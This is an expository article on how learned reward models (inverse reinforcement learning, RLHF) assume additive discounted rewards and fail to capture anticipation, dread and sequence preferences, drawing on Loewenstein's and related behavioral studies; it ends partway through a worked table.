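# Anticipation and sequence-dependent preferences in learned reward models

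## How learned reward models treat time

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what a person wants from what the person does, or from which of two things the person judges to be better. They produce a reward model, a function that scores states, actions or whole courses of events, and a second program can then learn to act in ways that score highly. Engineers use these methods when nobody can write the goal down by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Most reward models score a course of events by adding up the scores of its separate moments, often with less weight on the later ones. People do not always value events this way. They enjoy looking forward to good things, dread bad ones, and care about the order in which events come.

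Suppose a person buys an expensive bottle of champagne on Wednesday and could open it that evening, but keeps it until Saturday because looking forward to it is part of the pleasure. *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) lists storing champagne for a long time, pleasurably putting off a vacation and moving up a dental appointment as everyday behavior that seems to reverse ordinary impatience. A standard reward learner observes only that the champagne was within reach and the person did not drink it. It can attribute this to a weak taste for champagne, to some value in owning a full bottle, or to a careless choice. All three explanations are wrong, and the learner usually cannot represent the right one.

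### The standard framework

Two disciplines share the mathematics behind such learners. Econometricians began in the 1980s to estimate models of "dynamic discrete choice", in which a person picks from a few options again and again with an eye to the future. Machine-learning researchers started on the same problem more than a decade later and called it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both and find that they have converged on nearly the same equations. (Rust's own 1987 paper is one of the founding works on the economic side.)

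Both start from a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a description of a decision problem in five parts:

$$(S, A, p, r, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ the set of available actions. The transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the payoff of that one step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks payoffs that come later. A policy is a rule for acting, written as the probability of each action in each state:

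$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$$

The discounted return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, a reward of 10 counts as 10 today and as 8.57 three days from now. The value function, finally, is the return that a policy yields on average from a given starting state:

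$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G(\tau) \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

A rational agent, in this framework, follows a policy that makes $V$ as large as possible.

The champagne example is hard to represent in an MDP whose state records only whether the bottle is still full. Suppose drinking it gives a reward of 10 and each evening of keeping it gives a smaller reward $c$. Drinking tonight is worth 10, and keeping the bottle one more evening and then drinking it is worth $c + 9.5$ after discounting, so waiting is better if $c$ is above 0.5. The state is the same tomorrow evening, so the comparison comes out the same way. A rational agent therefore drinks on Wednesday if $c$ is below 0.5 and never drinks if $c$ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all plans tie, so no value of $c$ makes Saturday the single best day. A state that also recorded the date, or how long the person had been looking forward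 to the bottle, would solve the problem, but the modeler has to think of adding it.

The discounted sum predates machine learning. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces it to a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier economists had explained choices over time by a mix of psychological motives, including the pleasure of anticipation. Samuelson's discounted-utility model compressed these motives into a single number, the discount rate. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximize such a sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled the familiar formula for compound interest, in the view of Frederick and colleagues.

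### Learning a reward from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that best explains a record of someone's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward model with 360 million parameters, covering how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its route recommendations improved on the earlier ones by 16 to 24 percent.

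To infer anything, an IRL program needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Strict maximization will not do, since an agent that always takes the best action would do the same thing every time it was in the same state, and people vary. The usual answer is the Boltzmann choice model:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a')\right)}$$

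Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting well afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Pitis (2026) writes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that this rule, which programmers call softmax, is still the default model of variable choice in reinforcement learning. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give one justification for it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The Boltzmann formula follows if one assumes only that a person's average reward is within some margin of the best available, and that their choices are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$.

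In the champagne example, suppose Wednesday is worth 10, Saturday is worth 8.57, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula then gives waiting a probability of about 19 percent. Keeping one bottle until Saturday is mildly surprising, but the probability of keeping ten bottles in a row for three days each is less than one in ten million. If the program holds the rewards fixed and adjusts only $\beta$ to fit the ten choices, the best fit is $\beta = 0$, which means the model treats both days as equally likely choices even though the person waited every time.

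Disciplines interpret the randomness in choices differently, even where their formulas agree. In the econometric version, the person optimizes perfectly, and choices look random only because the analyst cannot observe everything the person considers. Maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, gives the agent a direct preference for keeping its choices varied. An earlier method, Bayesian IRL, treats departures from the best action as optimization errors, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise takes the Boltzmann rule to describe an inability to optimize the true reward. The interpretation matters for someone who waits on purpose, because an unexplained delay had a reason missing from the data on the econometric reading, but was a mistake on the error reading, and a helpful machine might try to correct it. Even the econometric version, in its standard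 form, does not fit the champagne drinker, whose pleasure builds from Wednesday to Saturday, because it assumes that the unobserved influences in each period are independent of earlier ones once the observed state is known.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed human contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. An answer took three to five seconds, and a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for getting scores out of pairwise comparisons:

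$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $\hat r$ is the reward model, a neural network. Training adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The difference in summed reward between two clips gives the odds that a person picks one over the other, just as a difference in Elo points gives the odds that one chess player beats another.

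This is the Boltzmann model again with $\beta$ set to 1. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula covers both kinds of evidence and that only the set of options changes. Someone who compares clips chooses between two trajectories, and someone who demonstrates a task chooses, implicitly, among all the trajectories they could have produced. Where $\beta$ appears explicitly, the common practice is to fix it at one value that stands for the overall noise in human feedback, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on such judgments.)

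The general formula of Jeon and colleagues assigns reward to a whole trajectory. Treating that reward as a sum over steps is a further assumption, and it determines how the model treats time. Suppose one clip earns step rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and another earns 3, 2 and 1. Both add up to 6, so the model predicts that people comparing them will split evenly, however strongly they prefer things to get better. Christiano and colleagues wrote in a footnote that leaving out discounting could amount to modeling the human as indifferent to when things happen in the clip. They thought that adding a discount factor, or inferring the person's own, would also be reasonable. The choice probably matters little for clips of a second or two.

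Later work still sums reward over steps, even for longer and more consequential behavior. *SENIOR* (2025), on preference-based reinforcement learning, states the assumption that a segment's summed reward determines the probability that an expert prefers it. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a method for autonomous vehicles, annotators choose which of two drives has the more ethically appropriate sequence of actions, and the model scores each drive by a plain sum over its steps. Discounting does not help capture a preference for improvement. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a discounted return in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rising clip above would score 5.23 and the falling one 5.61, so at $\beta = 1$ the falling clip would have a 59 percent probability of being preferred. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 gives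 the falling clip the higher score.

### Four assumptions about time

The formulas above rest on four assumptions, and a person can violate any of them without being confused. Frederick and colleagues reviewed the assumptions of the economists' version, the discounted-utility model, and report that experiments had found virtually every one to fail in at least some situations. They add that people whose choices depart from the model do not regard those choices as errors.

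Under what economists call additive separability, the value of a sequence is the sum of the separately weighted values of its parts. Such a sum cannot represent the preference of someone who would choose a week of evenly pleasant days over a week of highs and lows with the same discounted total.

The Markov assumption is that reward depends only on the present state and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a Markov reward as one that an agent can compute from its most immediate experience. Under this assumption, if the state describes only tonight's options, a diner's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant cannot depend on having eaten Italian food last night. Practitioners already relax the assumption slightly, as in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where the reward depended on the last four observations. Without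 the Markov assumption, additivity is a much weaker constraint. Bowling and colleagues point out that the value of a history can always be written as a sum if each step's reward is the change in value at that step, but such a reward may depend on everything that came before. They also prove exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express.

Standard discounting assumes that later rewards never weigh more than earlier ones. People commonly prefer improvement, and a worker who would rather have a fixed total of pay rise over the years than fall violates it if pay is all that counts. Researchers seldom test the assumption. Rawat and Rust note that analysts often take the discount factor as known in advance. Frederick and colleagues write that economists studying saving have sometimes read a negative discount rate as a sign that the model was wrongly specified. Even work that generalizes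 discounting tends not to let a future reward count for more than the same reward now. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, allow any discount function with a weight of 1 on the present and weights between 0 and 1 on the future. This includes hyperbolic discounting, where the weight after $t$ steps is $1/(1+kt)$, and functions that give a distant future reward more weight than a nearer one. Pitis, however, permits discount factors above 1 for particular actions in particular states.

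Loewenstein separates discounting, a preference for early over late utility, from devaluation, the change in an outcome's present value with delay, whatever the cause. An observer who ignored anticipation would measure devaluation and mistake it for a discount rate. In Loewenstein's model, the champagne drinker can discount all future utility in the ordinary way and still value Saturday's champagne above Wednesday's, because they enjoy looking forward to it in the days between.

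Rawat and Rust keep the reward $r$ and the agent's beliefs $p$ as separate parts of the model, so reward does not depend on what the agent believes. Beliefs only supply the probabilities for averaging over future rewards. If two people have identical weeks that end in a surprise party, except that a friend tells one of them about it on Monday, the model assigns both the same rewards from Monday to Friday. The champagne example most directly violates the assumption that reward is independent of belief, because the person's pleasure on Thursday, which Loewenstein calls savoring, comes from expecting Saturday.

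## Savoring and dread

Loewenstein treats dread, the displeasure a person feels now from expecting something bad, as the counterpart of savoring. Jeremy Bentham listed the pleasures and pains of anticipation among the ingredients of utility in 1789, and William Stanley Jevons later argued that people stock up on goods largely for the "anticipal pleasure" of looking forward to them. Loewenstein put the idea back into the standard model. His 1987 article reports a small survey that found preferences ordinary discounting cannot produce, and gives a formula for how much waiting adds to the value of an event.

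### The kiss and the shock

Thirty undergraduates stated the most they would pay now for each of five outcomes: gaining four dollars, avoiding a loss of four dollars, avoiding a loss of a thousand dollars, avoiding a non-lethal electric shock, and getting a kiss from the movie star of their choice. They priced each outcome with no delay and with delays of three hours, a day, three days, a year and ten years. Loewenstein told them to assume that every outcome was certain to happen on time.

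The three money outcomes lost value steadily with delay, as the discounted-utility model predicts, and at ten years were worth between a fifth and two thirds of their immediate value. But on average the students would pay 1.59 times as much for a kiss in one day as for an immediate one, 1.78 times as much for one in three days, and 1.31 times as much for one in a year. The ratio fell below 1 only at ten years, when it was 0.64. The students would pay about the same to avoid a shock delayed by up to three days as to avoid an immediate one, but 1.23 times as much to avoid one in a year and 1.84 times as much to avoid one in ten years.

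Loewenstein chose the kiss partly to rule out other explanations for waiting. People sometimes postpone a pleasure to prepare for it, as when they skip lunch before a feast, but three days of preparation can hardly improve a kiss much more than one day. People also save things that will be scarcer later, but a movie star's kiss is about as scarce now as it will be in three days. He suggests that people who can save and borrow money have no reason to let their private feelings about time affect how much they value delayed money.

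These choices were hypothetical, and nobody received a kiss or a shock. The peak at three days is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.49, so it is not clearly distinguishable from the value at one day, or even from 1, and a few very high answers can greatly raise an average of ratios. Two other hypothetical questions in the same article also suggest that people like to delay pleasures and get chores over with. Of 37 students, 84 percent preferred dinner at a fancy French restaurant next weekend to dinner there this weekend. Students also named the smallest immediate payment they would accept for spending three hours cleaning hamster cages. They asked for an average of 30 dollars to do the job within the next week and 37 dollars to do it in a year, though under ordinary discounting they should have asked for less for the later job.

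### The model

Loewenstein's model values a single future event that the person is sure will happen. The event starts $T$ days from now, lasts $L$ days, and gives a constant utility $u$ at each moment while it lasts. (From here on $r$ is a discount rate and $a$ a measure of vividness, not the reward and the action of the previous section.)

At any moment $t$ before the event, the pleasure of anticipation adds up all the utility that the event will bring, with less weight on the parts that are further off:

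$$g(t) = a\int_T^{T+L} e^{-d(z-t)}\,u\,dz = \frac{a\,u}{d}\left(1-e^{-dL}\right)e^{-d(T-t)}$$

The parameter $d$ sets how fast anticipation fades with distance in time. Someone with a low $d$ is preoccupied with the future and already savors a holiday that is months away. Vividness, $a$, is higher for events that are easy to picture and that affect a person strongly when pictured. Because the function is exponential, savoring grows slowly while the holiday is far off and fastest just before departure, as Jevons had described.

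Savoring is itself a utility that arrives over time, so the person discounts it at the ordinary rate $r$, just like the utility of the event. The present value of the whole plan is the discounted savoring from now until the event, plus the discounted event:

$$V(T)=\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,g(t)\,dt+\int_T^{T+L}e^{-rt}\,u\,dt$$

Loewenstein assumes that $d$ is larger than $r$ because people take account of distant outcomes, for instance by saving for retirement, even when thinking about them gives no pleasure yet.

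The formula becomes simpler for a brief event. Let $L$ shrink toward zero while the event's total utility, $uL$, stays at 1. Savoring at time $t$ is then $a e^{-d(T-t)}$, and the two integrals come to

$$V(T)=\frac{a\left(e^{-rT}-e^{-dT}\right)}{d-r}+e^{-rT}$$

where the fraction is the value of savoring and the last term is the value of the event itself.

A person gains by postponing if $V$ rises as $T$ moves up from zero. The first short stretch of waiting adds savoring at the rate $a$ and takes value off the event at the rate $r$, so for a brief event the condition is just $a > r$. For an event of any length it is

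$$\frac{a}{d}\left(1-e^{-dL}\right) > 1-e^{-rL}$$

The longer a pleasure lasts, the less reason there is to postpone it. The later weeks of a long event add almost nothing to savoring today, because anticipation discounts them at the steep rate $d$, but delaying the event postpones all of them. With the rates in the example below, a person would postpone a pleasure that lasts an hour or a week, but would immediately start one that lasts more than about 40 days. Loewenstein observes that the things people put off tend to be short and intense, and that anticipation prolongs a benefit that would otherwise end quickly.

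Greater vividness, $a$, favors postponing a pleasure, and other people can manipulate it. Some American school districts strapped student drivers into a wheeled chair, ran it down a ramp at five miles an hour and stopped it abruptly. Loewenstein doubts that the students learned many facts from this. He thinks the chair raised $a$ by making a crash less abstract, so that they would dread one enough to drive more carefully. The effect of $d$ on how long it is best to wait is ambiguous.

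### Discounting and devaluation

Take a brief event worth 1 in total, with $r = 0.01$, $d = 0.3$ and $a = 0.1$ per day. These numbers are for illustration only. (The kiss in the survey kept its value for far longer than this event does.)

| Days until the event | Value of the event itself | Value of savoring | Total, $V(T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 1.16 |
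| 7 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

The total peaks just after day 7 and returns to its starting value by day 30, although the person discounts all future utility, from both savoring and the event, at a constant 1 percent a day.

Discounting here is the constant 1 percent, and devaluation is the change in the last column, which depends on the two dates being compared. An observer who didn't know about savoring would estimate a discount rate of about minus 7 percent a day from comparing today with tomorrow, roughly zero from comparing today with day 30, and the true rate of plus 1 percent from comparing day 30 with day 60. Loewenstein concluded that, in general, estimates of discount rates from short delays are more biased than estimates from long ones, and that a rate measured on one kind of good may not apply to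 another. An IRL program that fits a single discount factor to such choices has the same problem.

On day 7, the person faces the same comparison as at the start, with the event worth 1.00 now and waiting another week worth 1.21. Taken literally, the model has them keep postponing, like the champagne drinker whose state was the same every evening. Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency, because the usual kind is giving in earlier than planned. He thinks it does happen. Some children hoard their Halloween candy until it goes stale, and some adults keep saying they desperately need a vacation while they let their vacation days accumulate. In his view, people usually stop postponing because they can savor an event only if they believe it will happen. Someone who has already broken one plan to open the bottle cannot quite believe in the next, so the next wait brings less pleasure.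 Reservations and promises to other people also help prevent postponement.

### Getting it over with

For a bad event, all the signs flip. If the event in the table is a dental appointment worth minus 1, its value is minus 1.00 today, minus 1.21 in a week, and minus 0.74 in two months. Someone who can put the dentist off past day 30 will do so, while someone who has to go within the month will ask for the first available slot. Loewenstein thinks people commonly behave this way, avoiding the dentist until a reminder card arrives and then wanting to go immediately. Brevity and vividness matter as they did for pleasures, so people should be most eager to get bad events over with when they are short and easy to imagine. Nobody should want to hurry a lasting harm, such as Loewenstein's example of losing a leg.

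Experiments with real pain support the basic idea. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) had 35 people choose between different numbers of moderately painful shocks at different times, up to about 15 minutes ahead, and then delivered what they chose. Two did not mind the shocks. Of the other 33, eight always took the earlier shocks, however many there were, and another twelve leaned toward earlier pain. Seven ignored timing, four preferred to wait, and two disliked intermediate delays most, as the dental example would predict. Participants picked the larger number of shocks in about a third of their choices.

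Story and colleagues also fitted competing models of dread to these choices, using the same softmax rule that reward learners use. A model in which each moment of waiting is equally unpleasant did much worse than one in which dread grows exponentially as the pain approaches, as Loewenstein had assumed. The model that best balanced fit and simplicity did not discount the dread itself. This is unsurprising over 15 minutes and provides little evidence about waits of months. When the experimenters described the same outcomes as relief from a higher number of shocks, people had a weaker preference for having the pain sooner.

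The evidence from animals is weaker than it once looked. Loewenstein cited a 1959 experiment in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one, along with signs of fear in rats that had to wait. In *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats*, rats again preferred the earlier shock, but the researchers found no sign that waiting was unpleasant. The choices fitted a different explanation, in which a shock spoils the rewards that come soon after it.

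Dread may also explain the sign effect, the finding that people discount losses less steeply than gains. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) use a simplified model in which each unit of waiting adds dread equal to a fixed fraction of the loss. At short delays, the measured discount rate is then the true rate minus the rate of dread. If the true rate is 5 percent and the rate of dread is 2.5 percent, a loss seems to be discounted half as fast as a gain. If the rate of dread is 7.5 percent, the measured rate is negative and the person takes the loss at once. Savoring lowers the measured rate for gains in the same way, so dread explains the sign effect only if it is stronger than savoring.

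### Dread is stronger than savoring

Most of the evidence suggests that dread is easier to find than savoring. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* (Hardisty, 2011), a dissertation whose chapter on dread has Shane Frederick and Elke Weber as co-authors, reports an attempt to repeat the kiss question with 103 people at a Harvard laboratory. Only six would pay more for a kiss in three days than for a kiss tonight, and only one mentioned the pleasure of anticipation. By contrast, about two thirds of 56 Michigan undergraduates would rather eat nine mealworms today than nine next week, and over half of these still chose today even if waiting meant eating only eight.

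A larger study in the same chapter asked people to rate ten good and ten bad events, scoring both the event itself and the wait for it from −100 to 100. Among the 169 participants who passed an attention check, the wait averaged +18 for good events and −45 for bad ones. Much of the gap arose because people reported dread more often than savoring. When they did report these feelings, the average strengths differed little, at 65 for dread and 57 for savoring. For all twenty events, people who found the wait more pleasant were more inclined to postpone the event, even after the analysis controlled for how good or bad they expected it to be.

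Having a leg amputated drew the most dread of the twenty events, and it was also the one people most wanted to put off. This fits Loewenstein's point about lasting harms, although he had no data on leg amputation when he made it.

Loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, does not seem to fully explain why dread is stronger than savoring. Hardisty and co-authors tested this by offering participants a good and a bad event together and keeping the 128 pairs that people were unsure whether to accept. Their indecision suggests that the two events roughly cancelled out. In these pairs, waiting for the good event averaged plus 24, and waiting for the bad event averaged minus 57. The final sample was small, at 62 people, after the attention check removed 46 others.

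Hardisty and Weber (2020), in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, give the explanation that has since become standard. People enjoy imagining a coming pleasure but dislike waiting for it, while for a coming pain both the imagining and the waiting are unpleasant. In Loewenstein's terms, impatience subtracts from $a$ for good events and adds to it for bad ones. A person whose net $a$ falls below $r$ will want the good thing now, even though they enjoy looking forward to it. Hardisty and Weber base this on three main studies and twelve supplementary ones. *Get it over with, or procrastinate?*, a 2020 report on Medical Xpress, describes one in which participants ate jelly beans at different times, some in pleasant flavors and some tasting of dirt or rotten egg, and rated their feelings about the ones still to come. In a field test on Facebook, an advertisement asking whether people were worried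 about retirement expenses drew 43 percent more clicks than one asking whether they were looking forward to retirement benefits. The advertisements differed in more than the emotion, so this is only loose support.

A better test compares future events with past ones, which can't be anticipated. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting*, by Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso, reports six such studies with 1,077 participants. The gap in discounting between gains and losses was larger for future events, and it varied with how people felt while anticipating or remembering the event. The studies ruled out loss aversion and uncertainty as explanations.

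*Waiting for Merlot* (Kumar, Killingsworth and Gilovich, 2014) found that consumers do get value from anticipation, and more of it from experiences they plan to buy than from possessions. Its evidence included reports people gave during their daily lives and news stories about people waiting in line. But savoring will be rather small when averaged over many goods and people, and someone who delays a pleasure to savor it, such as by keeping champagne until Saturday, is likely to be in a minority.

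### Evidence from a national panel

Laboratory studies ask people to imagine an event and say how waiting for it would feel. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, instead looked for dread and savoring in the British Household Panel Survey, which was not designed to measure either. The survey interviewed the same people every year from 1991 to 2008. Each year it asked whether they were better or worse off financially than a year ago and whether they expected to be better or worse off a year later. It also asked twelve questions about their state of mind, such as whether they were losing sleep over worry. Using 125,026 interviews with 13,969 people, Dawson and Johnson estimated how a person's well-being, on a scale from 0 to 36, differed between years when that person expected a financial change and years when they expected none.

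People's well-being was 0.58 points lower in years when they expected to be worse off, but only 0.09 points higher in years when they expected to be better off, so the ratio of dread to savoring is about 6.2. Changes that had already happened had larger effects, minus 1.06 for a loss and plus 0.52 for a gain, and their ratio of about 2 matches the usual estimate of loss aversion. Dawson and Johnson reason that if loss aversion accounts for a factor of 2, dread must be about three times as strong as savoring for outcomes that matter equally. In the dental example, tripling $a$ to 0.3 would mean that a person prefers to go at once unless they can postpone the appointment by more than 71 days, instead of 30.

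The ratio of 6.2 is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for savoring, its denominator, runs from 0.03 to 0.16, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to over 20. The well-being questions also focus on distress, so they might detect dread better than pleasure, but this can't fully explain the result, because the same questions detected actual gains well enough. A harder problem is that people answered the questions about their mood and their expectations in the same interview. Feeling low may make someone expect the worst, and someone who knows their job is at risk may be suffering from much besides the thought of next year's income. Dawson and Johnson reduce this problem by comparing each person with themselves and controlling for circumstances in the current and following year, but they state that their results are correlational.

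They also found that people who savor more tend to dread more, with a correlation of about 0.43. This fits the idea that vividness depends partly on the person, not only on the event.

The last part of the study relates dread to risk-taking and patience. Under the proposed mechanism, a risky prospect gives people something to savor and something to dread at once, so waiting for the result is unpleasant on balance if dread is stronger. People with a larger gap between dread and savoring should therefore avoid risks and want matters settled soon. In the data, people with a gap one standard deviation larger scored only 0.13 points lower on a ten-point scale of willingness to take risks, and only about one point lower on a 0-to-100 scale of patience. The link with risk was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included both loss aversion and personality traits, especially neuroticism,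 while the link with patience shrank but remained. The patience scale covered behavior such as sticking to a diet and spending money wisely rather than waiting for uncertain news, so it tests the mechanism only indirectly.

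## Preferences over whole sequences

Savoring and dread concern single events, but people also care about how several events are arranged. Two such preferences are easy to confuse. A preference for improvement is wanting the better events to come later, and a preference for spreading is wanting the good events spaced out instead of bunched together. Moving a single fancy dinner from the first of three weekends to the second satisfies both, so it is often impossible to tell from one choice which preference someone has. The difference matters for reward learning because a sum that gives later events more weight can represent a preference for improvement, but no weighted sum can represent a preference for spreading. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, report surveys that show both preferences and build a model from them.

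### Dinners, friends and an aunt

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant. Of the 86 percent who preferred the French dinner, 80 percent wanted it in one month rather than two. But when they were to have both dinners, one in one month and the other in two, 57 percent put the French dinner last. If preferences follow a weighted sum, wanting the French dinner sooner implies a larger weight on the earlier date, while putting it last implies a larger weight on the later date. At least 37 percent of this group must have given both answers.

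The same thing happened when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home most nights anyway, so "French in one month" and "French in one month, home in two" describe practically the same events. If only the description has changed, no score for a trajectory, Markov or otherwise, can match both answers.

In another survey, 48 visitors to a Chicago science museum scheduled two weekend trips, one to an abrasive aunt who cooks terribly and one to former colleagues they liked. When the trips were this weekend and next, 90 percent put the aunt first. The share was 52 percent when the trips were this weekend and 26 weeks from now, and 83 percent when they were 26 and 27 weeks from now.

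Suppose each date has a fixed weight $w$, regardless of what else is on the calendar. Then seeing the aunt first is better exactly when the later date has the larger weight, so most people's answers imply $w_1 > w_0$ and $w_{27} > w_{26}$. If the weeks in between follow the same pattern, the weights rise every week and $w_{26}$ is far above $w_0$. Almost everyone should then choose to see the aunt first when the trips are six months apart, but only about half did.

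Loewenstein and Prelec describe the middle answer as a reversal, although 25 of the 48 still put the aunt first. The argument doesn't depend on a reversal, because the odds for each week multiply under the Boltzmann choice model with fixed weights. The 83 percent result gives odds of 5 to 1 for a single week, which would compound to more than a billion billion to one over 26 weeks, but the observed odds were 25 to 23. Weights that rose between the two pairs of weekends in the survey and fell at other times would fit the majority answers, but it is hard to see why anyone would have them.

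Loewenstein's model of savoring and dread explains only part of this. It allows someone to prefer visiting the aunt this weekend to next weekend, yet prefer a six-month delay to both. But value in that model has a single peak as delay increases, so a person for whom six months is past the peak should prefer to see her in week 27 rather than week 26. At least 10 of the 48 visitors gave the opposite answer. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people apply a preference for improvement to events that seem to form a unit, such as visits on adjacent weekends but not visits half a year apart. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, are less sure that the pairing matters, because people might want to get the visit to the aunt over with even if it were the only one to schedule.

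### A common third dinner

The clearest evidence for spreading comes from 37 Yale undergraduates who planned three weekends. They chose between A and B, and then between C and D. Loewenstein and Prelec (1991), in *Negative Time Preference*, give the results:

| Option | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | 16% |
| B | Home | French | Home | 84% |
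| C | French | Home | Lobster | 54% |
| D | Home | French | Lobster | 46% |

The third weekend is the same within each pair, so under additive separability it cancels. Writing $F$ for the French dinner and $H$ for dinner at home, the difference in value is the same in both pairs:

$$V(A)-V(B)=V(C)-V(D)=(w_1-w_2)\,\big(u(F)-u(H)\big)$$

Anyone who prefers B should therefore prefer D. A Boltzmann or Bradley-Terry model with additive rewards also predicts equal percentages in the two pairs, however noisy the choices are. Instead, the share who wanted the French dinner first rose from 16 to 54 percent, and at least 14 of the 37 students must have switched. (The 54 percent is only 20 people against 17, so the evidence lies in the shift and not in the new majority.)

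Option B puts its one treat in the middle of the period, and option C puts a treat at each end. Loewenstein and Prelec think people liked these options because they cover the three weeks more evenly. People might instead care about the change from one weekend to the next. Loewenstein and Prelec tested this by adding a weekend at home after the first and second weekends, so that the French and lobster dinners were never adjacent. Any value people attach to changes between neighboring weekends then cancels too. Among 51 museum visitors, 88 percent still preferred B to A, but only about half preferred D to C.

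### A model with two motives

The model that Loewenstein and Prelec propose compares a sequence with an imaginary one that has the same total utility, spread perfectly evenly. (In this section $\beta$ is the weight on improvement, not the rationality coefficient.) For a sequence of $n$ events with utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$, let $d_t$ be the total that the even sequence would have delivered by time $t$, minus the total that the real one has delivered:

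$$d_t=\frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\sum_{i=1}^{t}u_i$$

If $d_t$ is positive, the person has so far had less than an even share and the future is better than the past. If it is negative, the best is already over. The value of the sequence is

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t+\sigma\sum_{t=1}^{n}|d_t|$$

A positive $\beta$ means the person likes improvement. The last sum measures unevenness in either direction, so a negative $\sigma$ means the person likes good events spread out.

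The improvement term simplifies. The totals for the even sequence add up to $(n+1)/2$ times the total utility. In the real running totals, the event at position $t$ counts once at its own position and once at every later one, which makes $n-t+1$ times. Subtracting gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(t-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)u_t$$

With $\sigma=0$, the whole model is therefore

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[1+\beta\left(t-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)\right]u_t$$

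This is an additive sum. For three events the weights are $1-\beta$, $1$ and $1+\beta$, so a preference for improvement alone amounts to negative discounting. The weights depend on an event's place in the sequence rather than its date, so a program needs the sequence's start and end to compute them. If $\beta$ exceeds $2/(n-1)$, the first weight is negative, so a better first event makes the whole sequence worse.

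Spreading is different because it depends on the absolute value of $d_t$. Adding a lobster dinner in week three raises the even share for every earlier week, which can change a $d_t$ from negative to positive. Whether an early French dinner makes the sequence more or less even therefore depends on what comes later, and no fixed weight on week one can capture this dependence.

The four dinner plans show the effect. Let dinner at home be worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2, with $\beta=0.2$ and $\sigma=-0.3$. (Since $d_3$ is always zero, the table omits it.)

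| Plan | Utilities | $d_1$, $d_2$ | Improvement | Unevenness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | −0.67, −0.33 | −1 | 1 | 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33, −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| C | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 2.9 |
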